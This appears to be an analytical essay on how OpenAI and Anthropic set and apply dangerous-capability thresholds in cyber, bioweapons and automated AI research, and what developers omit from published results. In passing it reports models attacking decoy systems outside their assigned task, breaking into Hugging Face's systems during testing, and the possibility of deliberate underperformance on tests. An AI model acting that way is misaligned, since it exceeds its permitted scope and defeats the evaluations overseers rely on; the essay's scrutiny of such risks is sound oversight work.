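There were good reasons to treat Sol differently. It had failed at almost exactly the task that defines Critical. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Sol solved only 19 of 197 challenges on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. The company judged Sol to be at most slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 and still weak against hardened targets.

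OpenAI's test for Critical was about as hard as the threshold itself, so failing it was weaker evidence that a model was below the threshold than failing an easier test would have been. thezvi read the card's description as showing that Sol got reasonably close but never combined all the steps.

Evidence from August makes the gap look even smaller. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used a cybersecurity version of the model to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome that could together defeat its protective sandbox. People guided that work, so it doesn't show that Sol met the definition of Critical, but it does suggest that Sol's building blocks were worth taking seriously.

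"Below Critical" was a defensible best guess about Sol, but so was "cannot rule out". OpenAI wrote in June that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and cited this uncertainty as a reason for releasing Sol in phases. In February, similar uncertainty had been enough for a precautionary High classification. Applying the same rule to Critical would have restricted OpenAI far more, since the framework places conditions on development at that level. This may explain why OpenAI wanted stronger evidence, but the framework does not set a higher standard of proof for Critical.

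OpenAI later found another reason for caution with Sol. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests with decoy systems outside the model's assigned task. With its safeguards off, Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. A model that attacks systems outside its task can be dangerous even below the Critical level, and a verdict based only on ability leaves out this risk.

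### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September and published the system card two days later. OpenAI had replaced its old tests with harder ones, some public and some internal. The table gives results from the card, with figures from Android Central for ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The last two tests are from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
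|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Develop exploits for 41 known flaws in a browser component | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into working attacks | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
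| FrontierCyber | Reach a security goal on real software or hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training, and in one task the model failed with the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI then built a version of the benchmark with 20 serious flaws that had become public only after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

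The two exploit tests also score partial success differently. ExploitBench gives credit for each of 16 signs of progress towards a full exploit, much as the British institute counts steps, while ExploitGym gives credit only if the attack works. A developer that reports both can see whether a model is getting closer to a working exploit and whether it can produce one.

Two trials supervised by OpenAI's own security experts match the definition of Critical more closely than any of the automated tests. Astra was given a goal, the target's source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the search.

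One target was a hardened browser. Astra broke through after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. The other target was the core of a hardened operating system, where Astra gained full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. Sol had found pieces of such attacks in June, while Astra assembled complete ones.

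### Which condition Astra met

OpenAI did not say which condition it considered met. But it wrote that Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", which closely follows the zero-day condition. This wording is slightly weaker than the definition because it allows occasional human intervention. The experts intervened when they told Astra to try the official browser, although they gave it no technical help.

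A stricter reader could also question whether the results satisfy "many". OpenAI's experts reported on one browser and one operating system. Irregular also reported previously unknown flaws in widely used database software, a mobile device and a browser component, though it had switched off one of the browser's main protections. OpenAI has not explained how it combined these results or what "all severity levels" required.

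Irregular's overall finding seems to suggest the opposite. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the seven challenges in Elite, its hardest group. But Irregular and OpenAI may define "hardened" differently, and may have given the model different amounts of time and computing power. Seven failures are also compatible with a success rate of up to 35%.

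Later results leave the disagreement unresolved. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised security work, and rated it Critical as well. The card, as summarised in Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that this model also failed against fully hardened targets and solved none of 15 Elite challenges. But Mehraj's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. Those flaws were all in one program, though, and the definition of Critical involves many systems.

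The published evidence clearly shows that Astra can do what Sol could not, but it does not settle whether Astra fully meets the definition of Critical. OpenAI chose the stricter rating despite this doubt. If it had read the definition literally, it could have used Irregular's results to argue for another rating below Critical.

### Anthropic's restrictions without a threshold

Anthropic tests its models for hacking ability, but its policy sets no formal threshold for dangerous capability in cybersecurity. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber section in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model saturated nearly all existing cyber tests and could find zero-days and write working exploits with little human steering. Anthropic still restricted the model, limiting access to vetted partners through Project Glasswing.

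It did so because the model's abilities are dual-use: they help both defenders and attackers. This is also the best argument for doing without a threshold. A company has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so a model that is very good at finding flaws may make the world safer if software makers use it and less safe if criminals do. Who has access then matters more than whether the model's ability exceeds a particular level. A developer without a threshold can also restrict a model as soon as it is worried, without first deciding how many systems count as "many".

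The objection is that without a threshold, outsiders can't tell whether an earlier model should have had the same restrictions, or what result would have led Anthropic to release Mythos Preview to everyone. A threshold also obliges a company to decide whether a model has crossed it, even when the answer is inconvenient. And since California's law penalises developers for departing from their own frameworks, the state has much less to enforce when a framework doesn't include the limit.

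thezvi thought that Mythos would count as Critical under OpenAI's definition, though he called the right answer from the outside "clearly maybe". If he is right, Anthropic had a model at that level before OpenAI did, and the public never received a verdict that said so. Its customers were nonetheless under restrictions similar to those that OpenAI later placed on Astra's advanced abilities. Anthropic's approach worked about as well in this case, but only because the company chose to be careful.

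### What the verdicts changed

The provisional verdict on 7 August disrupted OpenAI the most. The company paused work that didn't meet its new security requirements and began to monitor every use in which Astra acted through tools. Many training and research jobs were still on hold eleven days later, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The paper reported that monitoring alone took about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models used.

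The verdict was one reason for the slowdown. Another was that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, a sign that testing itself carries risk. The company had paused part of its training for two weeks while it secured its research environment, and it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical four days after that run restarted, and by then it considered the safeguards good enough for release. According to the post of 1 September, the safeguards must keep attackers from using the model's critical abilities and contain the model if it acts without permission. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick a model into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for Sol. But OpenAI did not state what rate would have been too low for a Critical model. Outsiders also can't tell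 whether OpenAI confirmed the rating when the evidence was complete or when the safeguards were ready.

Because of the Critical rating, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work at first. OpenAI planned to extend access to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might also slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, even some unrelated to security.

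OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September, after further incidents with its agents. It resumed in October with stronger protections and no internet access for the models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

### The framework that OpenAI is rewriting

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as release, and to reflect what future models can do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes the rewrite as already under way. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that outside organisations were to take part, but that OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July.

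There was no sign of a new version by late November. OpenAI still used the old levels when it rated GPT-6 Cyber and when it found GPT-6.2 Astra to be High in self-improvement. OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May, before any of this happened, so it is not the new version.

The framework is overdue for a rewrite in at least one respect, because the April 2025 version does not specify the safeguard standards that development at Critical depends on. OpenAI has since had to work them out for Astra, and a new version could publish them and make them binding on later models. It could also define "many" and "hardened", now that there are real results to compare with the definition of Critical.

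Changing a threshold just after a model has crossed it is risky. OpenAI might define Critical more narrowly, so that a future model with Astra's abilities would rate only High and need fewer safeguards. OpenAI could show whether this had happened by rating Astra under both definitions, a step Google skipped with Gemini 3 Pro.

OpenAI also needs a level above Critical, like the higher tier that the EU Code calls for, if its ratings are to keep reflecting progress. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, six points more than Astra, but both models have the same rating, and a model that scored 100% would get that rating too.

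## The thresholds Anthropic reworded in 2026

By the time OpenAI announced its rewrite in August 2026, Anthropic had already reworded two of its thresholds. One, called CB-2, covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons, and the other covers the automation of AI research. Anthropic judged each of its leading models from June to September to be below both, although at least one may have been above the old CB-2.

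| Threshold | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Novel weapons (CB-2) | A model can "significantly help threat actors" make and use weapons with damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 | A model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons |
| AI research | A model can do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | Models can "fully substitute for all" of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration", probably because of automated research |

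Anthropic printed both the old and new wording of CB-2 in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May. The new wording came with version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The two previous cards, for Claude Mythos Preview (7 April) and Claude Opus 4.7, used version 3.1, so Anthropic made the change between early April and late May.

The AI research threshold changed in two stages. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and the accompanying Risk Report already counted dramatic acceleration as a danger alongside full automation. Anthropic later adopted the two-part test in the table, which its August Risk Report lists as a change since February. The test probably came with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective 2 April, because in the Mythos Preview card five days later Anthropic already estimated that AI had less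 than doubled its rate of progress.

Anthropic then issued verdicts under the new wording for Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, Claude Opus 5 in July, Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The August Risk Report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

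### Whether Mythos 5 crossed the old CB-2

Anthropic called the new CB-2 a clarification of what it had meant. It believed that its earlier arguments for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. But this would be true even if Anthropic had raised the threshold, since a model that can't significantly help a weapons team can't replace its leading specialist either. To show that the change was only a clarification, Anthropic would have to argue that a model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one.

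That is doubtful for Mythos 5, the first major model Anthropic assessed after the change. In the June card, the company wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but placed it below CB-2. The old threshold was the ability to "significantly help threat actors", nearly the same phrase. The old wording gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" only as an example of such actors, so better-funded teams would have counted too.

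The old threshold also required weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. If Mythos 5 could speed up a team's work but not bring such a weapon within reach, it would have been below the old threshold as well. The sentence about uplift doesn't show whether this was the case. Mythos 5 and the later models that Anthropic found to be about as capable plausibly met the old definition, but nobody outside the company can be sure.

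The new CB-2 is also stricter in one respect, because it covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model that could replace a top specialist in designing a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. Anthropic also defined its terms more precisely. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes. The scarce specialists number perhaps a few hundred worldwide, and the baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

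### The evidence on novel weapons

Anthropic used two automated tests for CB-2 when it assessed Mythos 5.1, both built with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In the first, the model receives RNA sequences with scores from an unknown experiment, then has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. On average, Mythos 5.1 did better than three-quarters of them, which was the lower of Anthropic's two levels. One of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best human.

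In the second test, which uses unpublished data, the model predicts which of 1,000 modified virus shells will assemble properly. Using only its own knowledge, Mythos 5.1 met the level Anthropic had set by outperforming a specialised protein model. The company describes both tests as necessary but insufficient indicators of the ability to design dangerous sequences, so people still had to judge whether the model had that ability.

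Experts in biological and chemical defence worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 meant it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it offered the rare insights of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No expert has given any Anthropic model a 4.

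These ratings support the conclusion that the model falls below the new CB-2 threshold, because only a 4 clearly corresponds to replacing one of a few hundred specialists. But under the old wording, a model that saves experts meaningful time, or advises them as well as a specialist would, could reasonably count as a significant help.

Another exercise came closer to testing substitution. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how crops could resist an engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists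 had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

This result suggests that the model can replace some specialist knowledge. But the task was defensive and concerned a crop disease, and a specialist with a PhD may be far from world-leading. Five teams are also too few for a firm conclusion. If specialists had no advantage, the two specialist teams would still take the top two places by chance one time in ten, so even the clearest possible ranking would have been weak evidence.

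Anthropic based its verdict on four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying. It had already found two of them in Mythos 5:

- The model rarely came up with new ideas. It recombined published knowledge and tended to arrive at the same design however people prompted it.
- It had poor strategic judgement. It accepted the user's framing, offered optimistic plans, and missed how errors build up over many steps.
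- It sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of published research, in ways that only someone who knew the field would notice.
- It was badly calibrated on technical details, giving guesses as firm numbers and drawing up protocols that ignored limits on space or staff.

These weaknesses are good evidence that the model can't replace a leading scientist, whose value lies largely in ideas and judgement, but weaker evidence that it can't help a team that already has some of both. Anthropic suspected that they were more pronounced in the version without safeguards that its experts had used, and this suspicion modestly reduced its confidence. Better prompts and tools partly corrected the weaknesses, although the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

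For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and no improvement on "several" of the disqualifying weaknesses. The model could have improved on others. A reader tracking progress towards CB-2 would want to know which ones, and how many weaknesses would have to disappear before the verdict changed.

### Stronger safeguards below the threshold

Anthropic placed Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 below CB-2, but restricted access to dual-use research biology more tightly than it had for weaker models. The public version of each Mythos model, called Fable, has the same weights with additional safeguards. Anthropic had also acted on the added risk from Opus 4 a year earlier without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold. But it said then that it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had the ability, whereas it published a determination that the newer models were below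 the threshold.

Opus 5 at first had weaker biological safeguards than Fable 5, although it scored about as well on many tests. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi asked why Fable needed stricter filters if Opus 5 did not. Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged the scope of tasks. So the decision to restrict a model's help also depended on experts' impressions of fairly similar models.

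Safeguards that don't depend on a verdict can still fail. The August Risk Report disclosed that Anthropic had used models without the required biological safeguards for part of the reporting period. The company fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, according to a summary on Webull. In October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* described an automated system for finding ways around the company's biological filters. The goal was to match everyone in its bug bounty programme combined, partly because the company might later have to stop attackers more sophisticated than the bounty could simulate, such as the well-funded weapons teams that CB-2 covers.

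### A doubling of the pace

The new AI research threshold has two conditions, and meeting either one is enough. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which Anthropic judges by whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

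Each part of that test is open to dispute. "Sustained" excludes a single jump, "AI-attributable" excludes a speed-up from more computing power or a new research idea, and measuring a doubling requires a normal pace for comparison. Anthropic measures its pace partly with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which it estimated scores of 159.5 for Mythos 5 and 162.0 for Mythos 5.1. It interpreted the results since Mythos Preview as one jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. It also used internal measures that it mostly redacted from the public version of its August report.

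Anthropic acknowledged that these indicators lag behind events. In his account of the August report, thezvi equates 1.5 points on the index with about a month of progress. If the pace doubled, the models would gain an extra 3 points over two months. But the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 3.8 points below the estimate to 7 above it, so Anthropic could have been moving twice as fast for two months before the index clearly showed it.

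The two-part test improves on the old wording by resolving METR's (2026) main objection to the February argument. A model that doubled the pace of research would now count even if it replaced nobody.

The first condition, however, is much harder to meet than the old threshold. Anthropic used to ask whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job and now asks about the whole research staff. When it surveyed sixteen employees about Opus 4.6 in February, it thought near-future models would very probably cross the old threshold. It has since written that Mythos 5.1 is not close to replacing its researchers, "especially relatively senior ones", which does not settle how close the model is to replacing a junior one. As in biology, a model that Anthropic placed below the new threshold could therefore have met the old one. Meeting it would have changed less than in biology, because Anthropic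 already had the security and the written risk analysis that the old threshold required.

### CoBench and the 26% index

Anthropic stopped running its older AI research tests because its models had exceeded the best human results on many of them. It now uses CoBench, an internal test based on problems its engineers have solved. The model receives a past snapshot of the company's code, logs, messages and documents, and has to work out what caused a fault. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found.

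Anthropic believes a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, and perhaps much higher. This makes CoBench a rule-out test with a published cut-off, which Anthropic's February survey lacked. According to thezvi, the August report gives 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. It gives 62.8%, 22 points below the cut-off, for Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release.

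The scores don't closely follow the models' general ability. Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor, and Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that Mythos 5.1 may have investigated for less time, but doubted that this had much effect on its score. More seriously, CoBench bears only on the first condition. A model that finds the cause of 60% of faults could save researchers a lot of time, and nobody has shown what score would correspond to a doubled pace.

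In September, Anthropic published an index showing that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Inc. Russia's report on a letter from the UK AI Security Institute. Leading means that Claude did the main part of the work under human supervision. AI was substantially involved in more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic had recorded no fully autonomous development of a new model. The institute cautioned that much of the evidence in its letter came from developers' own assessments.

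Claude could lead a quarter of the research work without doubling the pace. If research takes 100 days and Claude's 26 days' worth of it now takes no time, the other 74 days remain, so research goes 100/74, or about 1.35 times, as fast. To reach 2× this way, Claude would have to lead half of the work.

But Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. If that help made the other 74 days go 1.5 times as fast, they would shrink to about 49, and the overall pace would slightly more than double. The 26% figure is therefore consistent with a pace above or below the threshold. It also measures Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of research, which computing power can limit even when people get more done. Staff who used Mythos Preview reported a typical productivity gain of about 4×, but Anthropic estimated that its overall progress had sped up by less than 2×. METR suspected that the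 staff had overestimated their gain.

All three measures could be accurate and the verdict still be "below", because Claude could lead a quarter of the research and find the cause of most faults without replacing the staff or doubling the pace. METR's testing of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic included in its September card, broadly supported this account. METR had ten business days of access and the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. It concluded that the model would noticeably speed up researchers but probably could not reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR said it was not checking Anthropic's compliance with any threshold.

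### METR's estimate after eleven weeks

*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, describes METR's next investigation, in which staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers, at the company's invitation. They estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), at least on tasks that are easy to measure. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

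Unreleased models explain much of the difference from Anthropic's September assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that public models alone could support the company's interpretation that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. METR also had results for three stronger internal models, and with those included, progress looked like a steeper line instead of a single jump. According to thezvi, successive estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5× in the Opus 5.5 card to about 1.7× in a later card for a Haiku model, and then to about 1.9×.

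Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Whether it has been depends partly on how one reads "AI-attributable". If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8×, just below the 2× threshold. But the policy requires only that the acceleration probably result from automated research, so a doubling due mostly to AI would qualify.

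The estimate is also so uncertain that "below" is the wrong verdict under Anthropic's earlier practice. In 2025 Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards because its uplift was just under the limit. By the same reasoning, an estimate of about 2× against a limit of 2× should get at least a "cannot rule out" verdict. The September verdict was easier to defend because Anthropic's estimates were lower then, but Anthropic already knew that its measures would be slow to detect a change.

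The verdict matters because Anthropic plans to have protections in place by the time it reaches this threshold. According to Rodriguez, these include making its AI harder to steal and monitoring all of its AI development. The threshold also appears in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with Californian and European law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces an objection from the critic Nathan Calvin that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal use.

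### Clarifying a threshold or moving it

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February and dropped its pledge to pause. It said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve what had not, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. There is a good case for applying these aims to CB-2, because "significantly help" is vague and almost any strong scientific model significantly helps a team of experts. A threshold that every new model crosses no longer separates the most dangerous models from the rest. Under the new wording, the test is whether the model removes a specific obstacle to a novel weapon.

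thezvi accepts that developers must be able to relax a rule when they have good evidence, because otherwise they would never dare to adopt strict ones. But he argues that they change their rules too easily, especially when a model is about to test them. A threshold is supposed to commit a company to a response before it knows which model will trigger it or what the response will cost. If the company can redefine the threshold once a model comes close, the commitment does little to restrain it. He had made a related point about version 3.0, which he considered a plan that Anthropic could change at any time and that therefore rested on trust.

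He also thinks the new CB-2 is too narrow because it covers only one route to a novel weapon. A team of ordinary scientists might succeed without any brilliant insight if a model let them try many more designs or greatly improved their production and logistics. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 rated it very strong at operational planning and logistics, but under the new wording these strengths count for little unless they replace a scarce specialist.

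The timing supports his objection more than Anthropic's explanation. The new CB-2 took effect at most about nine weeks before the June card, and perhaps only a few weeks before. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training, so it may already have known how capable Mythos 5 would be, though no evidence shows that this prompted the change. As with Google's revised alert, Anthropic could have removed most of the suspicion by judging the model under both definitions.

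The change to the AI research threshold is easier to defend. thezvi found the new wording harder to parse but did not object to it, and it covers a danger that the old threshold missed. It also includes a number, so METR could compare its own estimate with the threshold, and an outsider could argue that Anthropic had crossed it. CB-2 has no number, so an outsider who believes Mythos 5 can "functionally substitute" for a leading specialist has no agreed way to show it.

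## What developers withhold from published results

The missing number for CB-2 is one of many gaps in the public record. Developers test models without reporting the results, leave out how they obtained a score, redact passages, and publish little about models they use only internally. This secrecy sometimes protects the public from attackers but sometimes protects only the developer.

### Tests without results

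Meta's April 2025 model card for Llama 4 described tests of whether the model could help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack, but gave no scores. Amazon released Nova Premier at the end of that month but did not publish its full assessment of the model's biological, cyber and AI research risks until July. Google had a similar delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

When a result is missing, readers can't tell whether the developer left it out because it was alarming. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of looking safe on any one test, and its developer runs five independent tests. The chance that the model looks safe on at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so a developer that published only good results would usually have one to publish. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years. Nothing suggests that Meta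 or Amazon hid bad results, but readers couldn't check without scores on the day of release.

California law would now require a large developer to publish test summaries for its frontier models, but a company can still release a model below the law's computing limit with a card like Llama 4's. Meta has also accepted some outside scrutiny. In early 2026 it joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

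California requires companies to publish results when they release a model, and much less is public about unreleased models. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and has not disclosed the model's self-improvement rating. Anthropic has disclosed more about Model 2, though it has no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scores roughly 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index. But The Next Web reported that Anthropic had not put Model 2 through the full set of pre-release tests, so some of the missing results may not exist.

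### What each reason covers

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this information, though the reasons apply much more strongly to some kinds than to others. An attacker could learn from the questions in a weapons test, or from a model's answers to them. Questions that become public can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then show only that the model remembers the answers. Details of a company's safeguards can help someone get around them. Rivals could also copy a method or work out how far ahead a company is.

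| Information | Best reason to withhold it | What the developer can usually still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Misuse, and leaks into training data | The number and type of questions, and a harmless example |
| Cut-off score | Weak | The number itself |
| Elicitation method | Trade secrets, or tricks that also defeat refusals | Attempts allowed, tools, and whether safeguards were off |
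| Weaknesses in safeguards | Security | How often attacks succeeded, and whether the company has fixed the flaw |
| Results on unreleased models | Trade secrets | A verdict for each threshold |

Developers can publish a cut-off, such as 80%, without revealing the test questions. OpenAI published that figure for its test of biological risk, and Anthropic published 85% for CoBench, so both companies evidently think some cut-offs are safe to disclose. A model that could read the cut-off during training and aim just below it undetected could also score very low without knowing the cut-off, so keeping it secret would do little to prevent deliberate underperformance. In practice, the legal risk of making precise promises may be a stronger reason to withhold cut-offs.

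McCaslin and colleagues also mention attention hazards, where malicious users learn from a report that a model does something well. This could justify leaving out which stage of weapon-making a model helps with most, but not the overall verdict, which most developers publish anyway.

When details really are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. That way, readers don't have to rely on the developer alone.

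### The STREAM standard

That advice is part of STREAM, a proposed reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It applies to sets of questions about chemistry and biology, though McCaslin and colleagues think others could extend it fairly easily to cyber or self-improvement tests. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and not all of them apply to every test.

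| Group | What a report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test bears on, what score would rule the ability in or out, and an example question with a response |
| Construction and grading | How many questions there were and of what type, how the developer scored them, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact version tested, which safeguards were active, and how testers drew out the model's ability |
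| Model performance | Average or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people did and who they were, or why a human comparison would not make sense |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and the evidence for it, what would have disproved it, a forecast, the time allowed for interpreting results, and any notable disagreements |

Outsiders can also use the criteria to grade a system card. For example, they could apply them to OpenAI's report of o3's results on ProtocolQA, a laboratory-protocol test that the company had adapted to require written answers. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can make a test more valuable, but warn that outsiders can't follow them unless the developer documents them well. Requiring written answers also means that the criteria on grading apply, because a person or another model has to judge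 whether each answer is right.

OpenAI reported that the test had 108 questions and that the comparison group was 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Both details help readers interpret the results. With 108 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

OpenAI did worse on interpretation, leaving out information that would not have helped anyone make a weapon. It stated a conclusion, and its "on the cusp" warning came close to a forecast, but it gave neither a cut-off nor a result that would have changed its conclusion, the two criteria behind Stein-Perlman's complaint. Under the standard, developers should also report how long staff had to interpret the results before release. The public learned from the Financial Times, not from OpenAI, that testers had been given only days.

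McCaslin and colleagues found that developers frequently omit basic details of their methods. They also warn that some developers report only tests run with a model's safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on AI benchmarks of all kinds. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the settings used to generate answers. When a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the outside group supplied such details 16.6% of the time and the developer never did. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases.

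Most of these benchmarks are unrelated to weapons, and system cards may describe dangerous-capability tests more fully. But the details matter, because two careful organisations can get different scores on the same ordinary test. A single developer's score on a secret test deserves at least as much doubt.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a test that is far too easy. Full reporting lets a reader notice this, but even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat a test that relies on private questions or a private version of the model.

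### What Anthropic removed from its August report

In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave two grounds for redacting text: it would make misuse more likely, or it would expose business secrets without enough public benefit to justify the exposure. The company repeated both grounds in a February 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. Anthropic itself decides how to weigh its commercial interest against the public's.

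Anthropic's redactions are subject to some checks. Its technical employees can read the removed text, as can an internal team whose job is to find fault with the report. In 2025 the company also showed all of the removed text to METR and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. In its 2026 wording, the company promises access only to "some" external reviewers.

Readers sometimes can't even tell what kind of information is missing. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists one appendix in its table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]". Anthropic could probably have given it a title, such as "details of network security", without revealing anything useful to a thief.

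Anthropic removed most of its internal measures of how fast its research was moving, along with the whole account of one incident, from its 186-page August 2026 Risk Report. But it also disclosed a serious failure that it could easily have withheld. For eleven months, until April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off their logs. Anthropic published its February report during this period without considering these platforms, and it now rates the risk at that time as "low" instead of "very low".

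Anthropic reported the numbers, so outsiders can judge how thorough its investigation was. A Claude model searched the exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the 30 came from those 378, as many as about 34 of the 378 could still be concerning, at 95% confidence. Reading all 378 would have removed this uncertainty, which matters because Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its contractors.

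### A review by Anthropic's own model

Anthropic also gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and was favourable, but Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* says the model reviewed only the section on misalignment, not the chapters on weapons or automated research.

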